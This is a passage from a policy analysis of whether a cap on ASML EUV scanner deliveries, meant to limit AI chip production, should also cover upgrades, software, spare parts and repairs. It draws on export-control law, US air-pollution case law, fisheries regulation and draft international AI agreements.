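The tighter limit is probably how much hardware ASML could make and install. ASML expects to build stages, handlers and sources for about 85 scanners in 2027. It could install those parts in 3600Ds instead, but each set would add only 60 wafers per hour, while a new scanner provides 230. Using all the parts for upgrades would therefore add about a quarter of the capacity that the new scanners would have supplied.

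At 85 conversions a year, ASML would need more than two years to reach all 184 machines. If each conversion stopped a scanner for three months, the idle scanners would reduce the fleet's capacity in the first year by more than the converted ones added. Averaged over that year, total capacity would be about 1,500 wafers per hour lower than without the programme. In the second year it would be about 3,000 higher, equal to the capacity of 13 new scanners. ASML might go faster, since a conversion that keeps the old optics doesn't depend on ZEISS for new ones. But it has never done such work on this scale, and each conversion could take longer than three months.

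Packages that are mainly software would spread much faster, so most of the extra capacity in the first year of a freeze would come from the upgrades in the low and middle scenarios. Conversions would follow later if owners accepted the lost production.

#### What could weaken the response

A long freeze could also reduce the supply of new upgrades, because many of them start as improvements to new models. If ASML couldn't sell new models, it would have less reason to develop a new frame or new optics, and after a few years it might run out of ideas to adapt for installed machines. It might also lose engineers and suppliers. The boost to upgrades would then be strongest early on, and would come from technology that was nearly finished when the freeze began.

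If governments announced a freeze in advance, ASML could deliberately ship as many machines as possible before the deadline, some of them at reduced speed, and bring them up to specification afterwards. It has already finished early 3800Es in customers' factories, which, according to its annual report, moved a substantial part of EUV system revenue in 2025 into service and upgrade sales. Twenty machines delivered at 195 wafers per hour and later raised to 230 would add 4,600 wafers per hour, as much as upgrading every 3600D in the world to 185.

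## How existing law treats upgrades, spare parts and repairs

No government has capped deliveries of EUV scanners, so no law deals with upgrading them under a cap. But the United States and the Netherlands already control spare parts, software and repairs for other ASML machines in China. Their rules show how much control a government can keep over a machine after its sale, but are less useful for telling an upgrade from a repair. American air-pollution law is more useful for that, because regulators and courts have argued for decades over when work on an old power plant stops being maintenance.

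The disputes over servicing in China concern older machines, mostly immersion scanners, because export controls have kept EUV scanners out of the country.

### How export law divides a machine from its parts

The Netherlands applies the European Union's list of dual-use goods, which are civilian goods with possible military uses. The list has separate entries for equipment, software and "technology", which means the knowledge needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as drawings or an engineer's instructions. The entry for chipmaking equipment also covers components specially designed for it. The American list has the same layout because both follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some 40 countries agree on what to control.

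A productivity package might consist of a better collector mirror, new control code and instructions for setting both up. Export law treats the mirror as a component, the code as software and the instructions as technology. ASML may need permission for each, even if it already had a licence for the scanner. This applies even when ASML sends the code over the internet, because EU law counts an electronic transmission to a destination outside the Union as an export.

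Under both lists, once a government has authorised the export of a machine, the seller may also supply the minimum software and technology the buyer needs to install, run, maintain and repair it. This allowance does not cover upgrades.

The clearest line between repair and upgrade is in section 740.10 of the Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on dual-use exports. This section lets exporters send one-for-one replacement parts for a legally exported machine, and service the machine, without a licence. It defines servicing as inspection, testing, calibration or repair, and excludes work that improves the machine's "accuracy, capability, performance, or productivity" beyond what the government originally authorised.

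This definition suits scanners well. If ASML replaces a worn collector on an NXE:3400C with one of the same type, the scanner returns to 135 wafers per hour and the work counts as a repair. If a more reflective collector takes an NXE:3600D past its original 160 wafers per hour, the work counts as an improvement. Under the definition, the baseline is the machine as authorised, not its condition just before the work.

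The early NXE:3800Es would be a harder case. Whether their later upgrade to 220 wafers per hour counts as an improvement depends on whether the export licence described the machine as delivered or at its full specification.

Section 740.10 also relies on exporters to judge honestly whether their work qualifies, and officials discover a mistake only if they check the records. Since 2022, stricter American rules have overridden the section for advanced chip factories in China.

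### American limits on people

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China and what "US persons" may do there. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, American companies, and anyone in the United States. They need a licence to ship equipment to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, to help someone else ship it, or to service it, even if the equipment contains nothing American. The rule applies to factories that make logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, or advanced memory.

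The rule does not distinguish repairs from upgrades. An American engineer needs a licence both to fix a faulty sensor and to install a faster wafer stage. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it restricts work based on the engineer's nationality rather than the machine's output. ASML told its American staff to stop supporting customers in China, while its Dutch and Chinese staff could continue. A year later, the Commerce Department exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in allied countries.

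ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced factories, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still are.

A limit of this kind would be effective for EUV scanners only to the extent that ASML needed American staff. The United States has more control over the hardware, because ASML develops and builds EUV light sources in San Diego.

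### Dutch licences for machines already in China

Dutch controls apply to goods rather than people. In September 2023, the Netherlands began requiring a licence to export the NXT:2000i immersion scanner and later models. The United States then restricted two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, arguing that they contained American parts, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. On 6 September 2024, the Dutch government took over licensing for both. ASML (2024) cited the American provision that made this possible, under which the United States gives up its claim if the exporting country has its own control.

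ASML had already delivered many of these scanners to China, and it was unclear what the new rule meant for them. Four days later, the Dutch foreign ministry said that ASML needed a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for restricted machines it had already sold (Taipei Times, 2024). The ministry said the requirement covers software and technology "developed specially for this equipment", according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China Dutch government says*.

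A government can extend its control to machines exported years earlier by requiring licences for their parts. A Chinese factory that bought an NXT:1980i when the Netherlands required no licence now depends on parts that need one. This is the most useful part of the Dutch record for a delivery cap, because nearly all the scanners that chipmakers could upgrade would have been delivered before the cap began.

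The word "specially" leaves a gap for ordinary goods. The wafer-heating correction described earlier runs on commercial processors, which a chipmaker can buy from many sellers, so ASML would need permission only for the code. The gap is small because few of the parts that limit a scanner's throughput are ordinary goods.

Officials can still approve work that requires a licence. ChinaTalk reports that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service equipment in Chinese factories, including types the companies may no longer sell there. The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials decide each application, and they can change their approach without changing the law.

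#### The 1 per cent limit

Tom's Hardware reported that ASML is forbidden from raising the throughput of machines in China by more than 1 per cent. This limit comes closest to a numerical definition of an upgrade. If it applied to EUV scanners, it would rule out every package ASML has published, since those raise throughput by 5 to 22 per cent.

A limit this tight works only if inspectors measure increases from the scanner's rated throughput with a clean collector, because replacing a badly worn collector alone can raise throughput by nearly 10 per cent. The limit also needs to cover the total increase since a fixed date. If it applied to each visit separately, ten visits could add 10 per cent.

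### The MATCH Act

A bill now before the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, goes further than any of these rules. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. It would press allied countries to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment for China. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. One aim is to close loopholes in servicing, according to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

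The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act, 2026), defines servicing as any work on equipment or components, in person or remote. Its examples include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting and passing on good maintenance practice. Section 740.10 excludes improvements from its definition of servicing so that they need a separate licence. The MATCH Act puts repairs and improvements under one licence requirement, so officials who wanted to distinguish between them would have to do so case by case.

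Three weeks later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a milder text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Under a "presumption of denial," officials refuse an application unless the exporter shows a good reason to grant it.

| | As introduced, 2 April 2026 | Committee text, 22 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no stated policy of denial |
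| Exports to those factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Time for allies to adopt controls | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |

Under the committee text, a repair could fall under two standards. An engineer's visit would need a licence that officials could grant freely, but a spare part in the engineer's luggage would be an export and face a presumption of denial. ASML might therefore be allowed to diagnose a fault but not to supply the part needed to fix it.

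The text is also unclear about how officials should review licences for the visit itself. It requires them to certify each year that they review servicing licences "under the same standard", and this requirement comes directly after a clause on the presumption of denial for exports. It could mean that the presumption applies to servicing too, or only that the United States and its allies must use one standard.

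Both texts cover parts and software as thoroughly as machines. The committee's list of controlled equipment includes software, subsystems, parts and components. The bill would also let the United States claim authority over a foreign machine with any amount of American content.

The act is narrower than a worldwide cap. As written, it would not affect EUV scanners in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States, because it would apply only to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and any similar country that the Secretary of State adds. The original bill is the only version that also names Cuba. The act exempts foreign companies' existing factories in the listed countries, so Samsung and SK Hynix could keep supplying their Chinese plants. It would expire after five years.

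#### Where the bill stands

The committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8, according to wtfvote.us' *MATCH Act*. By July, its supporters were trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, according to a report posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to this on 3 December. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this version gives allies 150 days and requires American permission for servicing instead of banning it.

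The bill had not become law by 8 December 2026. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego considered it too broad and thought Congress might put it off until the following year. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington that week to try to stop it. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten had already called it "disproportionate and unacceptable".

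#### What a loss of service would do

Supporters of the bill expect its servicing rules to have a large effect. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that ending servicing could make the machines Huawei relies on obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who think China's advanced tools would stop working within one year.

ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful. ASML mostly employs local engineers in China, and they could keep repairing the same machines for a new employer. Unauthorised suppliers already copy many parts. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might supply replacements for the lasers that immersion scanners use as their light source. These are all predictions, because nobody has yet cut off a large, modern group of lithography machines from its maker.

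The same cut-off would probably disrupt EUV scanners more. Chipmakers could hire ASML's engineers, but they could not buy collectors or droplet generators from a rival supplier. A regulator would therefore have more power over EUV scanners by controlling parts than by controlling labour.

### What the controls have cost ASML

ASML's accounts suggest that existing controls have left most of its Chinese business intact. China accounted for about 30 per cent of its €32.7 billion in sales in 2025, or about €9.8 billion, according to Manufacturing Dive, which cites the company's annual report. ASML expects the share to fall to around 20 per cent in 2026, but its total sales have grown to roughly €44.5 billion, including its fourth-quarter forecast. Chinese sales would then be about €8.9 billion, only 9 per cent less than in 2025.

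These totals combine new machines with service and reflect swings in Chinese demand, so they don't show what the licensing of parts alone has cost. Still, a company that had lost the right to maintain its machines in China would be unlikely to sell so much there.

The MATCH Act could change this. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, most of what ASML expects to earn in China this year. The amount helps explain why the Dutch government has fought the bill so hard. A worldwide limit on service and upgrades could threaten more sales, depending on how much of ASML's €12.3 billion in Installed Base Management sales comes from EUV scanners.

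Much of what has been learned from export controls applies to EUV scanners. ASML already sorts its parts and software by legal category, applies for licences and trains its staff to follow them. Because there are only a few hundred scanners and a handful of owners, officials could review every upgrade package and every major part. But export law applies only when something crosses a border. Dutch licensing would cover most of the fleet, since most scanners are in Taiwan and South Korea, but it would not cover a part that ASML makes in San Diego for a factory in Arizona, or one it sends from Veldhoven to Intel's factory in Ireland, which is inside the EU.

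### Repair and upgrade at American power plants

Air-pollution law in the United States has a longer record of separating repairs from upgrades. In 1977, Congress required companies to get a permit and install modern pollution controls before building a large new source of air pollution, such as a power plant. This programme, New Source Review, exempted existing plants until their owners modified them. A delivery cap would similarly apply strict rules to new machines but not old ones, so owners under either system have a reason to keep improving what they already have.

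The Clean Air Act defines a modification as "any physical change in, or change in the method of operation of" a plant that increases its emissions. Taken literally, this could include a new valve. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore exempted routine maintenance, repair and replacement, but did not define "routine". It also generally let owners run an existing plant for more hours without a new permit.

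#### The 1990 ruling on Port Washington

The leading case concerned Port Washington, a coal-fired plant in Wisconsin whose five units had started up between 1935 and 1950 and had deteriorated badly by the 1980s. The owner, the Wisconsin Electric Power Company (WEPCO), planned to replace major parts, including several steam drums in the boilers, and keep the plant running until 2010. In 1988, the EPA decided that the work was not routine after considering its nature, extent, purpose and cost, and how often plants did such work.

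A federal appeals court agreed in January 1990, in *Wisconsin Electric Power Company v. Reilly*. Neither WEPCO nor the EPA had found a project of that size at any other power plant. But the court rejected part of the EPA's estimate of the added pollution, because the agency had assumed that the renovated units would run at full capacity all year, which they had not done in the past. A regulator who multiplied an upgraded scanner's rating by the number of hours in the year would make a similar mistake.

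The five factors would classify some work on scanners correctly. Replacing a worn collector with a new one of the same type is routine because customers do it regularly. Converting a 3600D to 220 wafers per hour is not routine because it would be costly, extensive and unprecedented.

Software updates would be hard to classify because they are cheap, quick and common, so four of the five factors would suggest that they are routine. Only an update's purpose would show that it is an upgrade. The improved collector raises the same difficulty when it replaces a worn one. The test works best on large, visible projects like Port Washington, while many of ASML's upgrades are small and easy to install.

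#### The 20 per cent rule

Utilities complained that they could not predict how the EPA would weigh the factors. Their concern grew in 1999, when the federal government sued seven power companies over work that some of them had done many years earlier. In October 2003, the EPA issued a rule with a fixed threshold. An owner could replace a component with an identical or equivalent one without a permit if the work cost no more than 20 per cent of the price of replacing the whole production unit. The work also could not change the unit's basic design limits, such as how much fuel it could burn in an hour, and the unit had to stay within its legal emission limits.

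Several states and environmental groups challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court in Washington suspended it before it took effect. The court struck it down in March 2006, in *New York v. EPA*. The judges reasoned that Congress had written "any physical change", so the EPA could not exempt a change that raised emissions just because it cost less than a certain amount. The older exemption, with its case-by-case test, remained in force.

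A cost threshold would work badly for scanners because it would let large upgrades through. Twenty per cent of the price of a $180 million NXE:3800E is $36 million. At a new scanner's price per wafer per hour, $36 million would buy an extra 46 wafers per hour, more than any package ASML has published for an NXE scanner. At the same rate, raising a 3600D from 160 to 185 wafers per hour would cost about $20 million, or 11 per cent of the price of a new 3800E. Converting it to 220 wafers per hour would cost about $47 million, which is over the threshold, but the work would pass if ASML split it into two jobs and regulators judged each one separately.

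The rule's condition on design limits suits scanners better. A scanner's rated throughput is roughly equivalent to a boiler's hourly fuel use, and a rule that held rated throughput constant would stop every productivity package while allowing repairs of any size. The court's objection would not apply to such a rule. It also would not prevent a legislature from writing a cost threshold into a new law, because the ruling depended on the wording of the Clean Air Act.

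#### Output per hour and output per year

A limit on hourly output leaves another gap, because equipment can still produce more by running for more hours. The US Supreme Court considered this problem in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* in 2007. Duke had replaced worn tube assemblies in its coal plants so that the plants could run for more hours. It argued that it needed no permit because their hourly emissions would not rise. The court held that the EPA could use the increase in annual emissions instead.

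Scanners have the same gap. If better parts raised a scanner's availability from 85 to 95 per cent, it could expose about 12 per cent more wafers a year with no change in its rating. The middle scenario for upgrades would add the same percentage to the whole fleet. A regulator could close the gap by counting wafers per year, but that would also limit owners who ran their existing machines better.

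The power-plant record is least useful for judging the size of the task. The EPA had to watch thousands of plants that used many different contractors, and it often learned of a project only years later. ASML supplies the upgrades for every EUV scanner, so officials could rule on each type of package once, before it went on sale, and make a few dozen decisions instead of thousands. But they would still depend on ASML to explain what each package does, and the company would earn more if officials classed it as a repair.

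### Fishing boats and gradual improvement

Fisheries show how a limit that counts only machines can be undermined. Many governments have limited the number of boats to protect fish stocks, and owners have responded by making each boat better at catching fish. After Canada limited the number of salmon boats in British Columbia in 1969, owners replaced small boats with larger ones. The government then restricted tonnage, and owners spent more on engines and equipment. *Technological Development and Fisheries Management* (Eigaard, Marchal and colleagues, 2014) estimates that better technology raises a vessel's ability to catch fish by 3.2 per cent a year on average. At that rate, a fleet with a fixed number of boats doubles its fishing power in about 22 years. To hold it steady, a regulator would have to retire roughly 3 per cent of the boats every year. The middle scenario for EUV upgrades,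 a gain of 12 per cent, equals less than four years of this growth, and the highest scenario, at 27 per cent, equals nearly eight.

The comparison with fishing holds only in part. A skipper can buy sonar, nets and engines from many companies, and regulators may never learn of the purchases. Scanner owners have to get their main upgrades from ASML, which rates each one in wafers per hour, so a regulator with access to its records could add up the gains almost exactly. Better photoresists, thinner pellicles and more skilful operation are much more like the fishing case, because they come from other suppliers or from the chipmakers themselves. Gains from these sources can also accumulate faster than gains from upgrades. The average EUV scanner's daily output grew by about 31 per cent a year between 2019 and 2022, mostly for reasons other than faster machines.

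## What a delivery cap would have to cover

Researchers who want to limit AI chip production have written a lot about who may buy chipmaking machines and how many chips a factory may produce, but almost nothing about changes to machines already running. A government that capped deliveries of EUV scanners would therefore have to decide for itself whether the cap should also cover hardware upgrades, software, spare parts and repairs.

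### Existing proposals

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that works on catastrophic risks from AI. It contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than people.

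The draft treaty counts lithography machines as AI chip manufacturing equipment. No member could sell or transfer such equipment, even to another member, unless the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, agreed by consensus. The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly than chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for much longer.

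Their articles on equipment, production and research do not mention upgrades, spare parts or servicing of lithography machines. The transfer rule might still cover a wafer stage or a collector, depending on whether a part counts as equipment when ASML ships it separately. It probably would not cover a software update. Another article restricts research on "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips". That could stop ASML from developing new upgrade packages, but probably not from installing existing ones.

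The limit on annual chip production would not prevent upgrades either. It is meant to stop countries from building spare capacity they could use after leaving the agreement, but it restricts output rather than capacity. A chipmaker could upgrade its scanners, stay under the limit and have the extra capacity ready if its government withdrew. The draft requires a departing state to give up or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment, but a government set on racing ahead might refuse.

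If spare parts did count as equipment under the draft, every replacement collector would need the consent of both the United States and China. China has no EUV scanners, so it could withhold consent and shrink its rivals' EUV capacity without losing any of its own.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only two would cap chip production, and only those two include export controls on chipmaking equipment. The comparison has no category for upgrades or servicing, but it groups similar policies together, so it could have left out a brief mention of either in one of the proposals.

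One of the two is Scher and colleagues' draft. The other, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), proposes quotas for AI chips, partly modelled on American production quotas for controlled drugs. It also proposes an international register of critical equipment and materials, with barcodes or radio tags to track physical parts. The suggested list includes EUV scanners, optics, lasers, pellicles and photoresists.

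Such a register would record many of the parts used in a hardware upgrade, and some improvements from suppliers other than ASML. But its purpose is to keep parts out of unapproved factories, so a better collector going to an approved factory would look like any other shipment. The list includes chip-design software but not the software that runs a scanner. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention equipment suppliers' support only as something governments could withhold from violators.

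Other papers list measures without drafting a full agreement. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes restricting access to EUV machines and inspecting factories to check that they stay below a maximum number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors also check whether factories have the manufacturing capacity they claim. Inspectors would need to know about upgrades to do that. Twenty NXE:3600Ds are rated at a combined 3,200 wafers per hour as delivered, but could expose 3,700 if each ran at the 185 wafers per hour that ASML reached in its own tests.

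Two proposals would restrict who can receive the machines, but neither would by itself limit how much an approved owner could upgrade them. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends allowing chipmaking equipment only into countries that are likely to accept verification later. Van Gerven (2026), in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports*, describes a proposal by Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten to sell ASML's most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely. Their main target is Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. Van Gerven disagrees and argues that only international agreements can set meaningful limits.

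### Four versions of a cap

A cap could apply to deliveries alone. A stricter cap would also freeze hardware upgrades, and an even stricter one would also freeze software that raises throughput. The strictest would restrict service and spare parts as well.

The table shows how much capacity the fleet could still gain from upgrades if ASML stopped delivering scanners at the end of 2026. It uses the middle scenario calculated earlier, in which each model reaches the best speed ASML has shown for it. The split between software and hardware is rough because it is based on the assumption that software alone could bring 3600Ds from 160 to 178 wafers per hour and 3800Es from 220 to 230, neither of which ASML has confirmed. The figures in brackets show how many new scanners would add the same capacity.

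| What the cap covers | Gain left if replacement parts must match the old ones | Gain left if ASML may fit better collectors as repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries only | 12% (34) | 12% (34) |
| Deliveries and hardware upgrades | 6% (17) | 8% (22) |
| Deliveries, hardware upgrades and throughput software | None | 2% (6) |
| All of these, plus service and spare parts | Capacity falls | – |

All four versions would also leave chipmakers free to use more sensitive photoresists and better pellicles.

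#### Deliveries only

This version is the simplest to run. Inspectors would compare ASML's shipping records with customs data and visit a few dozen factories to match serial numbers. They would not need to look inside a scanner or know anything about a chipmaker's products. Chipmakers would give up expansion but could do what they liked with the machines they owned. ASML would lose its sales of new EUV scanners but keep its upgrade business, which would help it retain the engineers that existing scanners depend on.

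The cap would need a rule on what counts as a new scanner. If ASML replaced a scanner's three modules and its light source but kept the old serial number, it would in effect have delivered a new machine. Counting every new bottom module as a delivery would prevent the largest conversions, which require one.

#### Hardware upgrades as well

A hardware freeze would rule out the biggest gains ASML might develop, such as converting a 3600D to 220 wafers per hour or fitting a 1,000-watt source to a 3800E. It would also be fairly easy to check, because the important parts come from very few suppliers and inspectors could compare the modules, laser and collector on each scanner with a list. But ASML would have good reason to shift its effort to software, which might provide about half of the gain in the middle scenario.

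Priced at the same rate per wafer per hour as a new 3800E, the hardware upgrades in that scenario would be worth about $3 billion in total. That is a modest loss for ASML compared with the roughly $15 billion a year it would already be losing in new scanner sales.

#### Throughput software as well

Adding software to the cap would block the fastest way to raise throughput. It would cost ASML about $3 billion more in upgrades. Inspectors would need to know which software each scanner runs and with what settings, and would probably need data on its actual speed.

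Chipmakers would worry about yield as well as throughput. Some updates fix faults or improve alignment, so a regulator that held up every update could reduce the number of working chips per wafer. The freeze would have to apply only to increases in throughput.

Output could still rise considerably, because running the scanners closer to their rated maximum would remain legal.

#### Service and spare parts as well

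This version suits a government that wants existing capacity to fall. It would be easy to enforce at first, since inspectors would only have to watch ASML's parts shipments and its engineers' visits. It would also cost the most, because chipmakers would lose output from machines they had already paid for and ASML would lose much of its service revenue.

### Is counting machines enough?

A complete freeze on deliveries would prevent most of the growth in the fleet's capacity, even if upgrades were still allowed. With the deliveries ASML is planning, capacity would grow by about 32 per cent a year in 2027 and 2028. If deliveries stopped and chipmakers took three years to install every upgrade in the middle scenario, capacity would grow by less than 4 per cent a year. A government might reasonably decide that this remaining growth was too small to justify inspecting scanners and their software.

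That reasoning is much weaker for a cap set near today's deliveries, because upgrades could then make up for most of the scanners that chipmakers didn't receive in the first year or two. It also weakens over time, because the gain from upgrades is limited only by the packages that exist, and ASML can develop more. A cap meant to last a decade should account for upgrades that nobody has announced yet.

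Upgrades would also be the obvious alternative for chipmakers that could not buy enough new scanners, because they are quick to install and need no new factory space. In July 2026, while ASML's deliveries were still rising, the company's Roger Dassen said of customers that "whatever they can do to increase productivity, they will take it."

Export controls on China show how buyers respond when a limit covers one type of machine. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Chinese chipmakers that could not get EUV scanners acquired older immersion machines and repurposed them. The parallel with field upgrades is imperfect, because a chipmaker can keep buying immersion machines every year but can install each upgrade only once per scanner.

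Freezing upgrades would affect chipmakers unequally. An owner of 3600Ds could miss out on up to 25 more wafers per hour from each machine, while an owner of new 3800Es already running at 230 would miss no upgrade that ASML currently offers. Many of the lost wafers would have been used for 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre chips, which include phone processors as well as AI accelerators, so a government concerned only with AI would also be restricting a good deal of other production.

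### Why a ban on service is different

A freeze on upgrades keeps a scanner at its present speed, but a ban on service slows it and eventually stops it. The assumed 3600D would fall from 160 wafers per hour to about 130 once its collector had lost 30 per cent of its reflectivity, and to 104 at a loss of 50 per cent. A broken droplet generator would stop it.

Reports on older ASML machines in China support the general point. Chipmaking equipment deteriorates quickly without regular maintenance, according to Fortune (2025). *New Momentum, Old Problems* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that abruptly ending ASML's deliveries or servicing would reduce the capacity of CXMT and YMTC, China's main memory makers, and raise memory prices.

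In 2024, when the Dutch government was reportedly planning to let ASML's service licences for China expire, Data Center Dynamics went further and concluded that SMIC and Huawei would no longer be able to make cutting-edge chips. That prediction was never properly tested. Fortune reports that the Biden administration had an informal agreement with the Dutch to limit maintenance, but that the Dutch backed away from it after Donald Trump won the election. A service ban would therefore fairly clearly reduce capacity, but it is not clear how fast.

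Some governments might want to hold in reserve the power to withhold supplier support. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let them use it against those who break the rules, while everyone else kept normal service. One advantage of this penalty is that ASML has no rival. But it is blunt, because it would affect every product the factory makes. It could also be slow. A collector typically lasts well over a year, so a chipmaker might have months of nearly normal production before the penalty hurt.

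### Upgrades hidden inside repairs

If service were unregulated, though, upgrades could be fitted as repairs. The simplest example is a better collector. Across the fleet, the gain would equal only about six new scanners, which would hardly justify closely supervising every repair.

But the collector is only one of several parts that determine the source's power. If ASML fitted stronger laser parts when the old ones wore out, and a better collector a year later, the two gains would multiply. Together they could provide the 40 per cent more light that would raise a 3600D's output to as much as 189 wafers per hour, even though every visit was a repair.

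A service contract could make upgrades even harder to notice. A chipmaker might pay ASML for a guaranteed number of wafers per day instead of for particular parts. ASML could then meet a higher guarantee by fitting better parts, without listing an upgrade on any invoice. A regulator would need to see the contract's terms as well as what ASML has installed.

### A like-for-like rule

A regulator could permit all repairs while holding each scanner to the performance it had on a fixed date. Under this like-for-like rule, a register would list each scanner's serial number, model, main modules, type of source and collector, software version and rated throughput with a clean collector. ASML could replace any part with one of the same type without asking permission, much as American export rules already allow one-for-one replacements.

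The register should list throughput at two doses. A stronger source and a faster stage can raise throughput by nearly the same amount at one dose but by very different amounts at another, as the figures for the assumed 3600D show.

| Condition of the scanner | Wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm² | Wafers per hour at 60 mJ/cm² |
|---|---|---|
| As registered | 160 | 104 |
| With 40% more light | 189 | 130 |
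| With 3 seconds less overhead | 185 | 114 |

In a test at 30 mJ/cm², an inspector would see that the scanner was too fast but could not easily tell why. A test at 60 mJ/cm² would show whether to examine the source or the stages. A test at 20 mJ/cm² alone could miss a stronger source, because the stages seem to limit the 3600D's speed at that dose.

#### When the old part no longer exists

The rule has to limit the scanner's performance rather than require identical parts, because ASML will not make every old part forever. It is already using up the last of the 3600D's optics. If only an improved collector were available, ASML could fit it and set the scanner's software to hold throughput at the registered level. The customer would keep a working machine, and might benefit from a collector that could wear for longer before throughput fell.

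This solution depends on a software limit that the owner cannot remove. Because the better hardware would stay in place, the owner could gain the extra speed immediately if the agreement collapsed. A regulator might therefore require ASML to keep making old collectors for as long as practical.

#### What happens to removed parts

Scher and colleagues' rules for AI chips are a useful model. Members would register their larger chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction. If the same applied to scanners, a removed collector or laser would stay on the register until ASML returned or destroyed it. Otherwise, owners could stockpile parts that might extend the life of a scanner due for retirement.

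The draft also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. The same notice period would be too slow for scanner repairs. At the average output of 2022, a scanner idle for 14 days would lose about 13,000 wafers. The draft's emergency exception lets members report a transfer as soon as they can, and repairs would need a similar exception.

#### Where to set the baseline

The regulator would have to decide how to treat machines that ASML has shipped below their full specification. If the register used the promised speed as the baseline, ASML could rush slow scanners out before the deadline and finish them later. If it used the speed on the day the cap began, customers could lose an upgrade they had already paid for. The second baseline is stricter and safer, and ASML could refund those customers.

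The cap would also need a small tolerance for measurement error. A 1 per cent tolerance, the limit reported for ASML's work in China, would allow the whole fleet to gain about as much capacity as three new scanners. A 5 per cent tolerance would allow the 3800E's entire increase from 220 to 230 wafers per hour.

If only like-for-like service were allowed, ASML would lose roughly the same $6 billion in upgrade revenue as under a freeze on both hardware and software, but it would keep its service income. Chipmakers would keep all their present output and could still expose more wafers through better uptime or more sensitive resists. To stop that too, a government would have to cap the number of wafers exposed instead of the number of machines.

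### What inspectors could prove

#### ASML's own records

ASML services every EUV scanner in the world, so it must keep track of what it has installed and where. Its orders, parts shipments and engineers' reports should show which upgrade package went to which serial number. Inspectors could compare these documents with ZEISS's records and customs data, and compare upgrade revenue with the packages ASML had declared.

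These records would be good evidence of what ASML sold, but ASML would profit from describing upgrades as repairs. A large deception would be hard to hide, though, because many of ASML's support staff would know of it and chipmakers' engineers would notice a faster scanner. Scher and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers, including suppliers' employees, and offering them asylum. The same protection could cover anyone who reported an undeclared upgrade.

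Physical checks would help enforce a cap on hardware upgrades. Under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving certain missile plants and X-ray some of them. Inspectors at a chip factory could examine deliveries in a similar way, and a new wafer stage or laser would be hard to hide. But they would not see a software update sent over the factory's network.

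#### Software licences

If ASML licenses each paid software option to a single machine, as makers of industrial equipment often do, a list of active licences would show which options each scanner could use. An inspector could compare the list with the register in minutes.

A licence would show only that ASML had allowed an option, not how fast the scanner ran. ASML could also include a speed increase in a general update that needed no new licence. The list would therefore be most useful for finding ordinary upgrades that ASML had sold openly, and much less useful against deliberate evasion.

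#### Machine logs

Logs of the scanner's work would be better evidence of its speed. The scanner presumably records the time, dose and fields for each wafer, because it has to measure its light to deliver the right dose and chipmakers need to trace faults to particular wafers. An inspector could use those figures to calculate how long a wafer should take.

For example, the assumed 3600D would need about 28.9 seconds for a wafer with 96 full fields at 46 mJ/cm². If the logs showed 24.2 seconds, its source would have to be about a third stronger than the register allowed. A few hours of production would reveal the difference without stopping the factory for a test.

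A worn collector could hide an increase in source power. If the collector has lost a quarter of its reflectivity, a source with 34 per cent more power looks almost exactly like an unmodified one. The best time to check is therefore just after ASML has installed a clean collector. If each collector lasts more than a year, checking all 380 or so scanners after every replacement would take at most about one visit a day.

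Chipmakers would resist handing over the logs, because a competitor could learn a lot about their processes from the doses, field layouts and wafer counts. Scher and colleagues face the same difficulty with AI training data, and their draft forbids inspectors to take data out of the training facility. Inspectors could read scanner logs under the same condition, since they would need to take away only the result of the comparison.

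#### Why software is harder

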